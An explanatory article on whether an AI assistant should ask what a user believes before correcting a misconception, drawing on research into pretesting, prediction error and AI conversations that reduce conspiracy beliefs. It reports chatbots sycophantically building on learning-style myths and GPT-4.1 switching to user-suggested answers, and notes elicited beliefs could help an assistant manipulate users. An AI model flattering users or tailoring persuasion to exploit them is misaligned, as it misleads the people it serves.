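# Should an AI Assistant Ask What a User Believes Before Correcting Them?

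## What does it mean to ask before correcting?

Some of the questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rest on a mistake. The user may state the mistake outright, or may ask for help with a task that only makes sense if something false is true. In direct correction, the assistant tells the user what is true, and why, without first finding out what they believe. In elicitation, the assistant gets the user to state what they believe, how sure they are or why they think so before it gives the information. Teachers, counsellors and doctors have long faced the same choice, and much of the evidence comes from their work.

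Most questions contain nothing to correct. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and judged that about 13 contained a false assumption. They think the share may be higher in fields like medicine and law, where lay users know less.

### The teacher and the seating plan

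Suppose a primary-school teacher asks an assistant how to seat a class by learning style, with visual learners at one group of tables, auditory learners at another, and "kinaesthetic" learners, who supposedly learn by doing, at a third. The plan is based on the matching hypothesis, the idea that pupils learn more when lessons come in their preferred mode. Surveys regularly find that most teachers believe it. In *Neuromyths in Education* (Dekker et al., 2012), 93% of the British teachers surveyed and 96% of the Dutch teachers agreed with it.

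An assistant may simply draw up the plan. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, tested three chatbots on twenty popular myths about the brain and learning. The models got 26–27% wrong when asked whether a myth, stated on its own, was true. When the researchers embedded the same myths in requests, such as one for teaching resources for "my visual learners", the models left 51–66% unchallenged. Adding a sentence that told the models to correct unsupported assumptions lowered that to 14–24%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the gap shows that a model can build on a myth in a request for help even when it would recognise the myth as false if asked directly.

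The assistant's verdict is its judgement of whether the claim is true and how strong the evidence is. "It's a myth" is a bit too quick. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, pooled 21 studies with 1,712 learners and found that matched lessons came out ahead by about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). But the matching hypothesis needs a crossover, in which visual learners do better with pictures *and* auditory learners do better with sound. If everybody does better with pictures, then pictures are just the better method and there is no reason to sort anyone. Only 26% of the outcome measures showed a benefit for at least two styles. Only five of the studies met the reviewers' quality standards, and the reviewers concluded that the gains were too small and too rare to justify wide adoption. A later review of 17 meta-analyses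 by Hattie and O'Leary, whose abstract appears in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), put the effect of matching at d = 0.04, which is almost zero. The two reviews disagree about the size of the effect, but neither gives the teacher a reason to rearrange the classroom.

The teacher may also be right about some closely related points. Pupils do have preferences about how they receive information. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also note that presenting material to everyone in both words and pictures helps, which is easy to confuse with a benefit from matching lessons to individual pupils.

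The assistant also can't tell from the request what the teacher believes, because teachers could type the same sentence for different reasons. One may think that matching lessons to learning styles improves results. Another may know that it doesn't, but have a school form with a box for learning styles. A third may only want some variety.

There is decent evidence that such teachers exist. Bresnahan, Peterson and Hattan (2024), in *Why educators endorse a neuromyth*, asked 60 American educators to choose between a lesson that sorted pupils by learning style and one that took the whole class through every mode. Of the 57 who gave usable answers, 82.5% agreed that matching lessons to styles helps, but only 45.6% chose the sorted lesson. One professor chose it but said that numerous studies had debunked learning styles. Others liked it because it gave pupils a choice or seemed more engaging.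 Newton and Miah (2017), in *Evidence-Based Higher Education*, surveyed 114 British academics and found that 58% believed in learning styles and 33% used them. As for the form, the education blogger @TeacherToolkit (2025) recalls that tens of thousands of teachers had to record learning styles on their lesson plans. Education Next's *The Stubborn Myth of "Learning Styles"* reports that official preparation materials for teacher-licensing exams in 29 US states include the theory, so a trainee might need it to pass.

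An assistant can correct only some of what these teachers think. "Matching raises test scores" is a factual claim, which the assistant can judge true or false. "Children should have a say in how they work" is a value, and "a lively classroom beats a quiet one" is, at least as most people mean it, an opinion. An assistant can discuss these or offer another view, but it has no right answer to give. OpenAI's published rules for its models make a similar distinction. The list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* has one rule about taking an objective point of view and a separate one about presenting perspectives from across a spectrum of opinion.

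A single sentence can mix fact and judgement. The claim that matching is "not worth adopting" combines a measured benefit with a judgement about how much a teacher's time is worth. A teacher could accept every number in the meta-analysis and still decide to try matching. The assistant can correct a wrong belief about the numbers and let the teacher decide whether the benefit is worth the time.

### Forms of elicitation

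An assistant that wants to ask first has several ways to do it:

| Form | What the assistant might write to the teacher |
|---|---|
| Open question about belief | "Happy to help with the seating. What do you think sitting by learning style will do for the class?" |
| Request for reasons | "What have you seen that makes you think your visual learners need different lessons?" |
| Prediction | "Suppose half your visual learners got a lesson in pictures and half got it as a talk. Which half would do better in a test, and by how much?" |
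| Confidence rating | "From 0 to 100, how sure are you that matching lessons to styles raises results?" |
| Request for permission to inform | "There's a fair amount of research on whether this works. Would you like a quick summary before we plan the tables?" |

These questions serve different purposes. The open question gives all three teachers room to answer truthfully. The request for reasons assumes that the teacher holds the belief, so it will puzzle or annoy the teacher with the form. A prediction ties the belief to a result that could turn out otherwise, unlike a vague "I think it helps". A confidence rating separates a firm belief from something half-remembered from a training day. In *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students' and Teachers' Later Reasoning*, Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge each idea true or false, rate their confidence on the same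 0–100 scale, and report how far the idea had influenced their daily lives.

Asking permission differs from the other kinds of question because the teacher can answer "yes, go on" without revealing any belief. It belongs here because motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, pairs it with questions that do bring out beliefs. A question about purpose ("Is this for a form, or for your own planning?") is also related. It is about what the teacher needs, but the answer will often reveal what the teacher believes.

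Real replies mix these forms of asking with hints of the answer. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply mentions that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, then asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. This reply requests evidence but already contains much of the correction. When the same user is distressed, the approved reply leaves out the question and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

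The assistant can also skip the question and infer the belief from the user's wording. To the teacher it might write:

> "You seem to assume that pupils learn more when lessons match their learning style. The research gives little support for that, so I'd choose the seats on other grounds."

Researchers have tried to automate this, usually by having a model list a question's presuppositions (the things it takes for granted), check each one, and then answer or correct. Wang and colleagues found that methods that catch more false presuppositions also wrongly dispute more true ones. On one set of artificial questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected about 94% of the false presuppositions, but also about 24% of the true ones. If those rates held for ordinary chat, with 13 false presuppositions in every hundred questions, the model would catch 12 false ones and wrongly dispute about 21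 true ones. When results were weighted for that mix, simply answering the question scored better overall than any of the special methods.

The failures in that study came mostly from bad fact-checking. In the teacher's case, the assistant can be right about learning styles and still be wrong about what the teacher believes, because a person may not believe everything their sentence presupposes.

### Correcting without asking first

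Direct correction leaves the teacher's beliefs alone and goes to the subject:

> "Seating pupils by learning style is unlikely to improve their results. Studies that match lessons to pupils' preferred styles find small or inconsistent gains, and a label like 'visual learner' can become a child's excuse to give up on other ways of working. I'd seat them by who works well together, and give everyone the material in both words and pictures."

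The point about labels comes from the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews teaching methods. The reply contains no claim that the teacher is mistaken, and it would work equally well for a colleague who had never heard of learning styles.

A refutation text does more. It names a common misconception, says that it is false and explains what is true. Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, built theirs in that order and ended each with a rhetorical question. For the teacher:

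> "No one has reliably shown that pupils learn more when teaching matches their learning style, though many people believe it. Pupils do have preferences, but following them does little for what they learn. Words and pictures together help most of the class, so there is little reason to sort pupils by style."

Correcting without asking means addressing the most common error and assuming the reader holds it. For a belief as widespread as this one, that assumption is usually right, and it saves a question. Even a good correction may have limited effects, however. Ferrero and colleagues found that student teachers believed the myths less right after reading the texts, but within 30 days belief had returned to about its original level. The texts also did little to change which methods the student teachers intended to use.

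A branching answer covers the few most likely beliefs or needs in one go:

> "If you're hoping this will raise results, the research gives little reason to expect it, and I'd seat pupils by who works well together. If the school needs learning styles on a form, you could ask each pupil how they like to work, record that as a preference, and teach as you normally would. If you mainly want variety, you could keep the seats as they are and teach the whole class with a picture, a discussion and something hands-on."

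*User Feedback on Conversational Correction Strategy*, one user's proposal on OpenAI's community forum, recommends something like this when a message has several plausible meanings and a clarifying question isn't practical. The drawback is a longer reply, in which the teacher has to read two sentences of advice meant for somebody else. That is bearable with three likely readings but wouldn't be with ten.

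The assistant can also correct first and ask afterwards:

> "The research gives little reason to think that seating students by learning style improves their results. I can still draw up a plan if you need one. What were you hoping it would do?"

If the assistant states the correct fact and then asks what the teacher believed, a teacher who closes the window after the first sentence still gets the fact. But the teacher's answer is a less reliable record of what they believed, because they have already read the assistant's view.

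### What a question can do

The simplest reason for an assistant to ask a question is to learn something about the user. By asking "What do you think it will do for the class?", it can find out whether it is talking to the believer or the teacher with the form. This is useful if the assistant would write something different to each of them, but a good branching answer, which covers both cases, can make the question almost unnecessary.

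Answering a question also affects the person who answers it. The teacher has to put a vague idea into words, and may notice a hole in it. *Debunking myths in medical education* argues that learners need chances to explore their own wrong ideas, and that hearing the right one is not enough. But a teacher who has just written three sentences defending learning styles may feel committed to the idea. Either effect could occur even if the assistant ignored the answer.

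The question "What have you seen in your class?" can come across as interest in a teacher's professional experience or, if the teacher only wanted a seating plan, as a demand for justification.

With a language model, the user's answer also becomes part of the context, the text from which the model produces its next reply. If the teacher writes "I've done this for ten years and it works", that sentence can influence the reply, along with whatever the model has on the research. On 6% of all questions in *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the user had suggested. This is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

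Finally, the teacher's answer makes it easier for the assistant to persuade them. Once it learns that the teacher dreads the next inspection, or trusts experience over studies, it can choose arguments to fit. This could help the teacher see why the evidence matters, but it would work equally well for selling them a learning-styles course.

These effects can occur separately. An assistant with notes from last week's conversation has the teacher's belief in its context without asking today. If the teacher instead fills in a questionnaire that the assistant never sees, the teacher has done the thinking, but the assistant has gained neither information nor leverage. An experiment could use these two arrangements to find out which effect matters.

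Few studies are designed to isolate the effect of asking. Lithander and colleagues had every participant judge each myth before any feedback, including the group that received none. Their comparison shows what feedback does for people who have already stated a belief, but not whether stating it helped. Bresnahan and colleagues put the choice of lesson before the belief questions so that the questions would not influence the choice. If a chatbot asks users what they believe, tailors its corrections to their answers, and changes more minds than a chatbot that discusses another topic, the effect could come from the users' own thinking, their feeling of being heard, the better-targeted argument, or just the facts.

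## Does stating a belief first help people learn the right answer?

Memory researchers have come closest to measuring the effect of asking by itself. In a typical experiment, one group guesses an answer before seeing it, another group just reads it, and both later take the same test. The guessers usually remember more, even when all their guesses were wrong. This is encouraging for the idea that an assistant should ask first, but most of the experiments used word pairs or short texts on subjects like porcupines, and the participants had no beliefs to defend.

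### Learning from a wrong prediction

Suppose pupils get 1 extra mark out of 100 when a lesson matches their learning style. The assistant asks the teacher with the seating plan to predict this figure, the teacher says 15, and the assistant then gives the correct answer. The difference of 14 marks is the prediction error. People pay more attention to things they didn't expect, so the teacher is likely to pay more attention to the correct figure than someone who had simply read it, and is then more likely to remember it.

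The learning theories behind this idea have a simple form:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (true answer − old estimate)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far one piece of feedback moves a person from their prediction toward the correct answer. If the rate is 0.5 and the correct answer is 1 mark, a teacher who predicted 15 marks ends up at 8, and a teacher who predicted 3 ends up at 2. The same correction moves the first teacher by seven marks and the second by one.

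Seabrooke, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of impossible tests*, call the memory version of this the error-correction hypothesis. It predicts that people learn more the further their guess is from the answer. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that this doesn't require anyone to feel surprised.

Some evidence fits that prediction well. *Knowledge acquisition is governed by striatal prediction errors* measured updating by combining how well people later recalled the feedback with how confident they were in it. Updating rose from 18.5% when there was no prediction error to 80% when the error was largest.

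Confidence seems to matter too. After seeing the right answer, people are often more likely to get it right next time if they had been sure of their wrong answer than if they had been unsure. Psychologists call this hypercorrection and associate it with work by Butterfield and Metcalfe. Surprise may explain the effect, since people are more surprised to be wrong about something they were sure of. A teacher who is 95% sure that matching works might therefore remember the correction better than one who is 55% sure.

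But people can remember a correction without accepting it. The confident teacher could recite the research perfectly a month later and still think the researchers were wrong.

### Predictions about contested beliefs

Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman (2021), in *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum*, tested the idea on beliefs that people do defend. They ran the experiment with 704 people, then repeated it with 1,073 people who resembled the US population. Participants first rated how strongly they believed each of 36 statements. One group then predicted evidence about the statements and immediately saw the correct answer, while the other group saw the evidence without predicting it. Everyone then rated the statements again.

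Vlasceanu gave an example in Eric Dolan's 2021 article, *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs*. You ask someone who believes the US justice system is fair to racial minorities how many times more likely an African American is than a White American to go to prison for a similar crime. After they guess, you tell them the answer used in the study, five times. Someone who guessed "twice" should change their mind more than someone who guessed "four times".

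The larger people's prediction errors were, the more they changed their beliefs, and the relationship was linear. People who made large errors also changed their beliefs more than people who made no prediction. The pattern held for Democrats and Republicans, and for beliefs associated with either party or with neither.

This is good evidence for asking people to make a prediction, but much weaker evidence for asking them what they believe. Both groups had rated the statements before they saw any evidence, and only the prediction differed. So the experiment supports an assistant asking "How many extra marks would you expect?" but gives little support for asking "What do you think about learning styles?"

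Someone whose guess was only slightly off, such as "four times", learns that they were about right and has little reason to change their mind. They might even take their good guess as a sign that they understand the whole subject. The straight-line result implies that people who are nearly right will change their beliefs only a little. It doesn't show whether they would have changed them more by just reading the answer, in which case asking first would have made the correction less effective.

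That comparison is hard to make fairly because the people who only read the evidence never made a guess, so nobody can pick out the ones who would have guessed well. The same problem affects the result for large errors. People who are far off have more room to move than the average reader, so some of their extra change may come from where they started. Comparing people with similar starting beliefs would help, but two people can give a statement the same rating and still make very different guesses about the evidence.

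The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Someone who guesses "twenty times" is further from the truth than someone who guesses "twice", but learns that things are less bad than they thought, so if they change their mind about the justice system, it could be in the wrong direction.

The teacher could run into both problems, because Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found a modest average benefit for matched lessons. A believer who had predicted a gain of that size would hear that their prediction was about right, and a sceptic who had predicted no gain would become more inclined to believe in learning styles. A better question would be about the crossover that the matching hypothesis requires: "Out of 100 measures in these studies, how many showed a benefit for at least two learning styles?" The answer is 26, and a believer would probably guess much higher.

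Writing the guess down may also help people be honest with themselves. After reading a surprising number, people can easily think "I more or less knew that", which psychologists call hindsight bias. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, argues that committing to a prediction may make it harder for people to reinterpret the evidence to fit what they already thought. The teacher can't easily claim to have expected 1 when "15" is still visible in the chat.

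### Guessing before reading

Psychologists have done much more research on plain memory, where they call the benefit of guessing first the pretesting effect. Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *The Pretesting Effect*, gave 64 Spanish students 80 pairs of weakly related words, such as "mouse" and "computer". Half the students saw the first word for eight seconds, guessed the second, and then saw the correct pair for five seconds. The other half read each pair for the full thirteen seconds. On later tests, the guessers recalled 60.9% of the second words, compared with 48.2% for the readers. The researchers excluded the few pairs that students guessed correctly, so the whole benefit came from pairs the guessers had got wrong.

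The guessers' lead over the readers was largest, at about 17 percentage points, when they got the answer at once. When they had to wait a day for it, their lead was about 9 points. That difference could be chance, but a second experiment, with 25 students and a two-day wait, had a similar pattern (20 points with immediate feedback and 12 with delayed feedback). When both the feedback and the test came a day late, the guessers had no reliable advantage.

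Although guessers remembered more overall, they sometimes learned their own wrong guesses. They got about 39% of the answers wrong on the final test, and about a quarter of those errors repeated their original wrong guess. So for roughly one pair in ten, the student gave the old guess instead of the correct answer.

The effect also occurs with prose, not only word pairs. Kliegl and Bäuml (2024), in *Interpolated pretesting can boost memory of related and distinct prose materials*, had 72 students read four short passages about the Big Bang. Half tried to answer seven questions before each passage and got about 2% right. They had a third less time to read, to offset the time spent on the questions. A day later they answered 34.9% of the same questions correctly, compared with 21.3% for students who had only read. With another 72 students and passages on unrelated subjects, including Neanderthals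 and the uses of garlic, the scores were 63.4% with questions first and 49.4% without.

The participants in these experiments were students, who have more practice at being tested than most people. However, Kliegl, Bartl and Bäuml (2025) found in *Making Guesses During Learning Can Be Beneficial for Older Adults' Memory* that guessing first can help older people too.

*Guessing as a learning intervention*, a meta-analysis by St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn (2023), provides the most useful overall estimate. It covers experiments in which people answered questions before a text or lecture and then had to find the answers in it. Answering questions first improved memory for the material the questions covered by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54, from 97 comparisons). The benefit for the rest of the text or lecture was almost zero (g = 0.04, from 91 comparisons).

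If the same holds in a chat, a teacher who predicts the effect of matching may remember that answer better, but won't remember the rest of the reply any better, such as the warning that labels can become an excuse. The assistant can't ask the teacher to predict every sentence, so it would have to choose its question carefully.

St. Hilaire and colleagues distinguish their experiments from ones like Mera's, in which the answer comes immediately after the guess. An assistant that asks a question and then answers it is closer to Mera's design. Because the user doesn't have to search for the answer, the near-zero benefit for other material may matter less when the correction is only two sentences long.

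### Whether the error does the work

If prediction error explains the benefit of guessing, bigger errors should help more. Seabrooke and colleagues tested this by showing 72 students Finnish words and asking them to guess first whether each was an animal or an item of clothing, and then what it meant. For *esiliina*, which means "apron", a guess of "scarf" was a small error and a guess of "horse" was a large one. After each guess, the students saw the right translation. For other words, they just read the translation for the same total time.

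The students later recognised more of the English words after either kind of error than after reading. But they did better after small errors than large ones, the opposite of what the error-correction hypothesis predicts. A repeat of the test with 44 new students gave the same result.

There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the seemingly contradictory finding by Vlasceanu and colleagues that large errors change beliefs most.

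Two differences between the studies may explain their conflicting results. First, they measured different things. Vlasceanu and colleagues measured how far a belief moved, and a belief that is nearly right can't move far towards the truth. Seabrooke and colleagues measured whether students recognised a word, which they could do just as well after a near miss. Second, the students guessing the meanings of Finnish words had nothing to base their guesses on. Someone who has never seen the word *esiliina* has no reason to be surprised that it doesn't mean "horse". If anything, Seabrooke and colleagues suggest, a near miss may be more surprising. People who guess about prisons or schools usually have some reason for their guess, so they can be surprised when it is wrong.

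The second explanation seems more important for an assistant. A user who has never thought about learning styles will probably give a number if asked, but the number may not reflect a belief, so the correction may not surprise them.

Seabrooke and colleagues gave another 44 students a harder test, in which they had to say whether a Finnish word and an English word had appeared together. The students knew they had seen "apron", but guessing didn't make them any better at knowing that *esiliina* meant "apron". In Mera's experiment guessing did help students connect the two words, perhaps because "mouse" and "computer" were already related. Most factual mistakes are more like Mera's pairs, since the false belief and the correction are about the same subject. But the Finnish result suggests that an improvement in memory isn't always an improvement in understanding.

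The main alternative to the error-correction explanation is that a question helps people learn by directing their attention to what they should look for. Chua and Pan (2026) studied guessing as a way to learn vocabulary and concluded that it improves attention to the correct answer and doesn't work only by bringing existing knowledge to mind. The two explanations overlap, because a surprising error is one way to get someone's attention. They differ on whether an easier way of getting attention would help as much.

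### Getting the benefit without waiting for an answer

Rivers, Berdelis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Covert Prequestioning Enhance Learning?*, looked for easier ways to question students before they read. Their students read passages of about 1,100 words on Saturn and Yellowstone National Park. In the first experiment, with 165 students, some typed answers to questions before reading and others answered in their heads. Both groups did better on those questions than on questions about a passage they had only read, and there was no reliable difference between the groups.

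The second experiment, with 315 students, added a group that read, instead of questions, statements of what was coming, such as "you will learn: The planet that lacks an internal magnetic field". The scores below are for the material that the questions or statements covered, and for a passage that the same students read without preparation.

| Before reading, students... | Score on material covered | Score on passage only read | Seconds per item |
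|---|---:|---:|---:|
| typed an answer | 62% | 49% | 15.4 |
| answered silently | 57% | 43% | 9.0 |
| read a statement | 57% | 46% | 7.9 |

Each group gained between 11 and 14 points, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the gains. The statements took about half as long as the typed answers.

Other research is more favorable to questions. Rivers and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schweppe and others in which questions helped more than statements of what was coming, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, and a 2020 study by Sana and others in which the advantage was much larger. They also note that, in the meta-analysis by St. Hilaire and colleagues, the benefit was 0.65 when people had to come up with an answer and 0.22 when they only read the question. These findings suggest that asking adds something, but a fair part of its benefit seems to come from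 telling people what to pay attention to, which an assistant can do without waiting for a reply.

For example, it could put a question inside an ordinary direct correction:

> "Before you read on, how many extra marks would you guess pupils get from lessons that match their learning style? The better studies find little or no gain, though most people expect quite a lot, so I'd seat the class by who works well together."

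A teacher can guess or, if in a hurry, skip to the last sentence, without having to send another message. This doesn't tell the assistant what the teacher believes, but it may still help the teacher learn more about the research.

A refutation text does something similar, since a reader who holds the misconception can notice the conflict without being asked what they believe. In Ferrero and colleagues' study of student teachers, the effect of refutation texts had faded within a month. But the evidence for guessing first mostly covers a day or two, so it would be unfair to compare it with a result measured after a month.

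The assistant could also ask the question after the correction, but studies of pretesting suggest that this is a bit worse. *Pretesting versus posttesting* reports five experiments with 1,573 people. Taking a test either before or after reading improved memory, but testing before reading led to higher scores overall.

However, asking students a question before teaching them the answer did not help in one classroom study. *Prequestions do not enhance the benefits of retrieval in a STEM classroom* (Geller, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) followed 62 students on a chemical engineering course. On fifteen days the instructor asked a question at the start of class and repeated it at the end, along with a new question on the same lesson. On a later quiz, students remembered material from the end-of-class questions 30% better than material they had not been asked about. Asking a question at the start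 of class as well made no difference.

Geller and colleagues describe an earlier study by McDaniel and others, which found that asking pupils questions beforehand had small benefits at best in middle-school science lessons. In one experiment, pupils scored 78% on material with a question beforehand and 76% on material without one. In a second, they scored 84% with a question and 79% without. The difference in one laboratory study had been 25 points.

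It makes sense that the effect shrank in class. Geller's students got no feedback on their opening answers and had to spot the relevant information in a 50-minute lesson, by which time some had probably forgotten the question. A chatbot can give the answer seconds after the guess, which is closer to laboratory conditions than to a lecture. Even so, the effect fell from 25 points in the laboratory to between zero and five in class, too large a drop to assume that the laboratory results will hold in ordinary use.

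### A user with no test to pass

The most obvious difference between these students and the teacher is that the teacher wants a seating plan and isn't trying to remember anything. If the assistant explains that learning styles are a poor basis for one and suggests a better arrangement, the teacher can use it today even if they soon forget the reason. Better memory helps only if the question will come up again. For a teacher it probably will, with next term's plan or the next training day. For someone who wants to know whether they can put a metal bowl in the microwave, getting the answer before they turn it on matters more than remembering it.

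The experiments also made guessing look less burdensome than it is in a chat. Mera's students spent the same thirteen seconds on each pair whether they guessed or read, and the answer appeared regardless of how hard they had tried. In a chat, a user who is asked a question has to write another message and wait for the reply, and can simply leave. Users who leave before the correction have gained nothing and still have the false belief. Mera and colleagues note that people are unlikely to correct their errors without feedback.

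Users may not notice that guessing has helped them. Mera's guessers expected to score 51% and scored 61%, while the readers predicted their own scores almost exactly. Seabrooke's students thought that making errors would harm their memory, when it had improved it. In a survey that Seabrooke and colleagues cite, 91% of undergraduates thought it moderately or very important to avoid errors while studying. By contrast, 69% of students in Rivers's first experiment rated questions before reading as more effective than reading alone. But those students had agreed to join a learning experiment and expected a test. A user who only asked for a seating plan might reasonably think less of being quizzed.

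This research applies best to the narrow case in which someone has a definite expectation that is badly wrong and gets the true answer immediately. In that case, there is evidence that predicting first can change beliefs as well as improve memory. The research offers much less support for asking people open-ended questions about their views, because hardly any of the experiments tested that.

The benefit also depends on the correction being right. A student who guesses "scarf" and then reads "apron" on the screen learns "apron", and would presumably have learned "glove" just as well if the screen had shown that by mistake. If an assistant asks for a prediction and then gives a wrong answer, the user may remember that wrong answer better than if the assistant had never asked.

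## Does knowing the belief make the correction work better?

Guessing an answer can help people learn it even if nobody reads the guess. An assistant can also use what the user writes to tailor the correction. For example, one teacher may believe in learning styles because some pupils stop listening whenever a lesson is mostly talk, while another may have picked up the idea from a training manual. A standard correction might not address either reason.

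Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had achieved so little because a general rebuttal can easily miss the evidence that matters to a particular person. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on different evidence. A language model can draw on facts about almost any theory, so it can answer a person's own evidence if it knows what that is.

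### Arguing with a person's own reasons

Suppose a participant thinks that the moon landings were faked. The experiment would go like this:

1. The survey asks for a conspiracy theory that the participant finds credible, and why. They write that the landings were faked, because the flag seems to wave and there is no wind on the moon.
2. The next page repeats this answer and asks for the specific evidence or events that led them to believe it.
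3. GPT-4 Turbo turns the two answers into one sentence, such as "The US government faked the moon landings."
4. The participant rates how sure they are that this sentence is true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
5. The survey software assigns them at random to talk with the model about their theory or about something unrelated, such as whether cats make better companions than dogs.
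6. If the topic is their theory, the model receives the theory, the participant's reasons and the rating, along with an instruction to change their mind. It might reply that the flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. They exchange three rounds of messages, which takes about eight minutes.
7. The participant rates the same sentence again.

Before the conversation starts, each participant states a belief, gives reasons for it twice and rates their confidence. Most users of an assistant would tolerate far less questioning.

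In the first study, with 774 believers, discussing the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points more than discussing something unrelated (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). More than a quarter of those who discussed their theory ended with a belief score below 50, compared with 2.4% of the others. A second study found a difference of 12.3 points. Belief also fell by about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to how they saw the world, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 11. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

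These are large effects for a short conversation, but the comparison group heard no arguments against their theories. The 16.8-point difference is between a tailored correction and no correction, so it doesn't show how much a standard correction would have achieved.

### Which parts of the conversation matter

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to try to find out why they work. In their first study, 1,290 believers talked with GPT-4.

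| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (standard conversation) | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| The model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants hear that the exchange is a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants hear that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
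| The sentence they rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| They rate the belief before the second question about reasons | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| The model persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the last change clearly made a difference. Without facts or arguments, the model lost about two thirds of its effect.

The similar results in the other rows are only weak evidence that those changes make no difference. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. For example, announcing the aim to persuade might reduce the effect by a third. (Whether an assistant owes users that announcement is an ethical question that the result doesn't settle.) It is fairly safe to conclude only that none of these changes removes most of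 the effect.

The model that had to avoid facts received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, as the others did, but it responded with analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, it used its first message to ask the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups. So knowing a person's reasons does little good if the assistant has nothing relevant to say about them.

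*Just the Facts* shows that facts are necessary when the model knows why a participant believes a theory. It had no group in which the model had plenty of facts about the theory but didn't know the participant's reasons. Such a group would be more useful for deciding whether to ask, because it would test whether the model needs to know those reasons.

The short replies contained about half as many words and a third fewer factual claims, yet they did an estimated 2.7 points better, and the interval makes a loss of more than about 1.5 points unlikely. This suggests that the model did not succeed by giving people a large amount of information. The researchers think that the right evidence may matter more than the amount, which would be a reason to find out what each person's evidence is. But the model knew each person's evidence in both groups, so that explanation remains a guess.

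The researchers also had another model rate how each conversation's first message tried to persuade. Beliefs fell more in conversations where that message scored higher on facts and evidence, while rapport made no detectable difference. "Facts and evidence" included both rebuttals of the participant's own claims and alternative explanations, so this analysis can't separate the effect of tailored facts from that of general ones either.

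### One question and one answer

A user who came for help with something else, such as a seating plan, may not want three rounds of argument. The second study in *Just the Facts*, with 903 believers and GPT-5.2, tested a shorter version. One group had the standard conversation, another read a single message that responded to their reasons, and a third chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat.

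After allowing for the small fall in the unrelated chat, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. The interval runs from 58% to 101%, so the extra rounds may add a fair amount or nothing. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points, about a third of the conversation's effect.

Of the experiments, this one most resembles an assistant that asks "What makes you think so?" and then gives one good answer. It also resembles an assistant that doesn't ask because the user has already given their reasons. For example, if the teacher's first message includes the sentence about pupils who stop listening, the assistant can respond to it straight away.

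The shorter format also lost fewer participants, who were all being paid to stay. About 5% left during the conversation, compared with less than 1% during the single message, although technical failures caused some of the departures.

### Tailored conversations against standard texts

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) compared a tailored conversation with a text that was the same for everyone. Its 375 participants rated their belief in 16 misconceptions about psychology. The most popular was learning styles, with an average rating of 85 out of 100. Each participant then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest. Some went on to discuss that statement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given their explanation and rating. Others read a textbook-style passage on the subject or had an unrelated chat.

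These are the average ratings from the people who completed every survey:

| | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After adjustment for where people started, the conversation beat the passage by 9.8 points immediately afterwards (interval 3.0 to 16.5) and by 12.2 points after ten days (3.0 to 21.3). At two months the difference was 8.1 points (−1.1 to 17.3), so it could have been zero. Corbett and Tangen describe the two groups as converging. That seems too strong, because the gap at two months is about as wide as it was on the first day, though the estimate is less certain.

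The passages were a rather weak comparison, though, because Claude also wrote those, with an instruction to address each myth indirectly, "without explicitly mentioning or refuting it". Claude didn't always follow that instruction. The passage on brain use ends by calling the 10% claim a myth, and the one on classical music says there is no scientific support for the idea that hearing it makes children smarter. The passage on memory compares it unfavourably with a video camera, but doesn't present the belief that memory works like one as an error the reader might be making, as a proper refutation text would. The conversation was more direct than most of these passages, and it was also tailored and interactive. Any of these could account for the ten-point difference.

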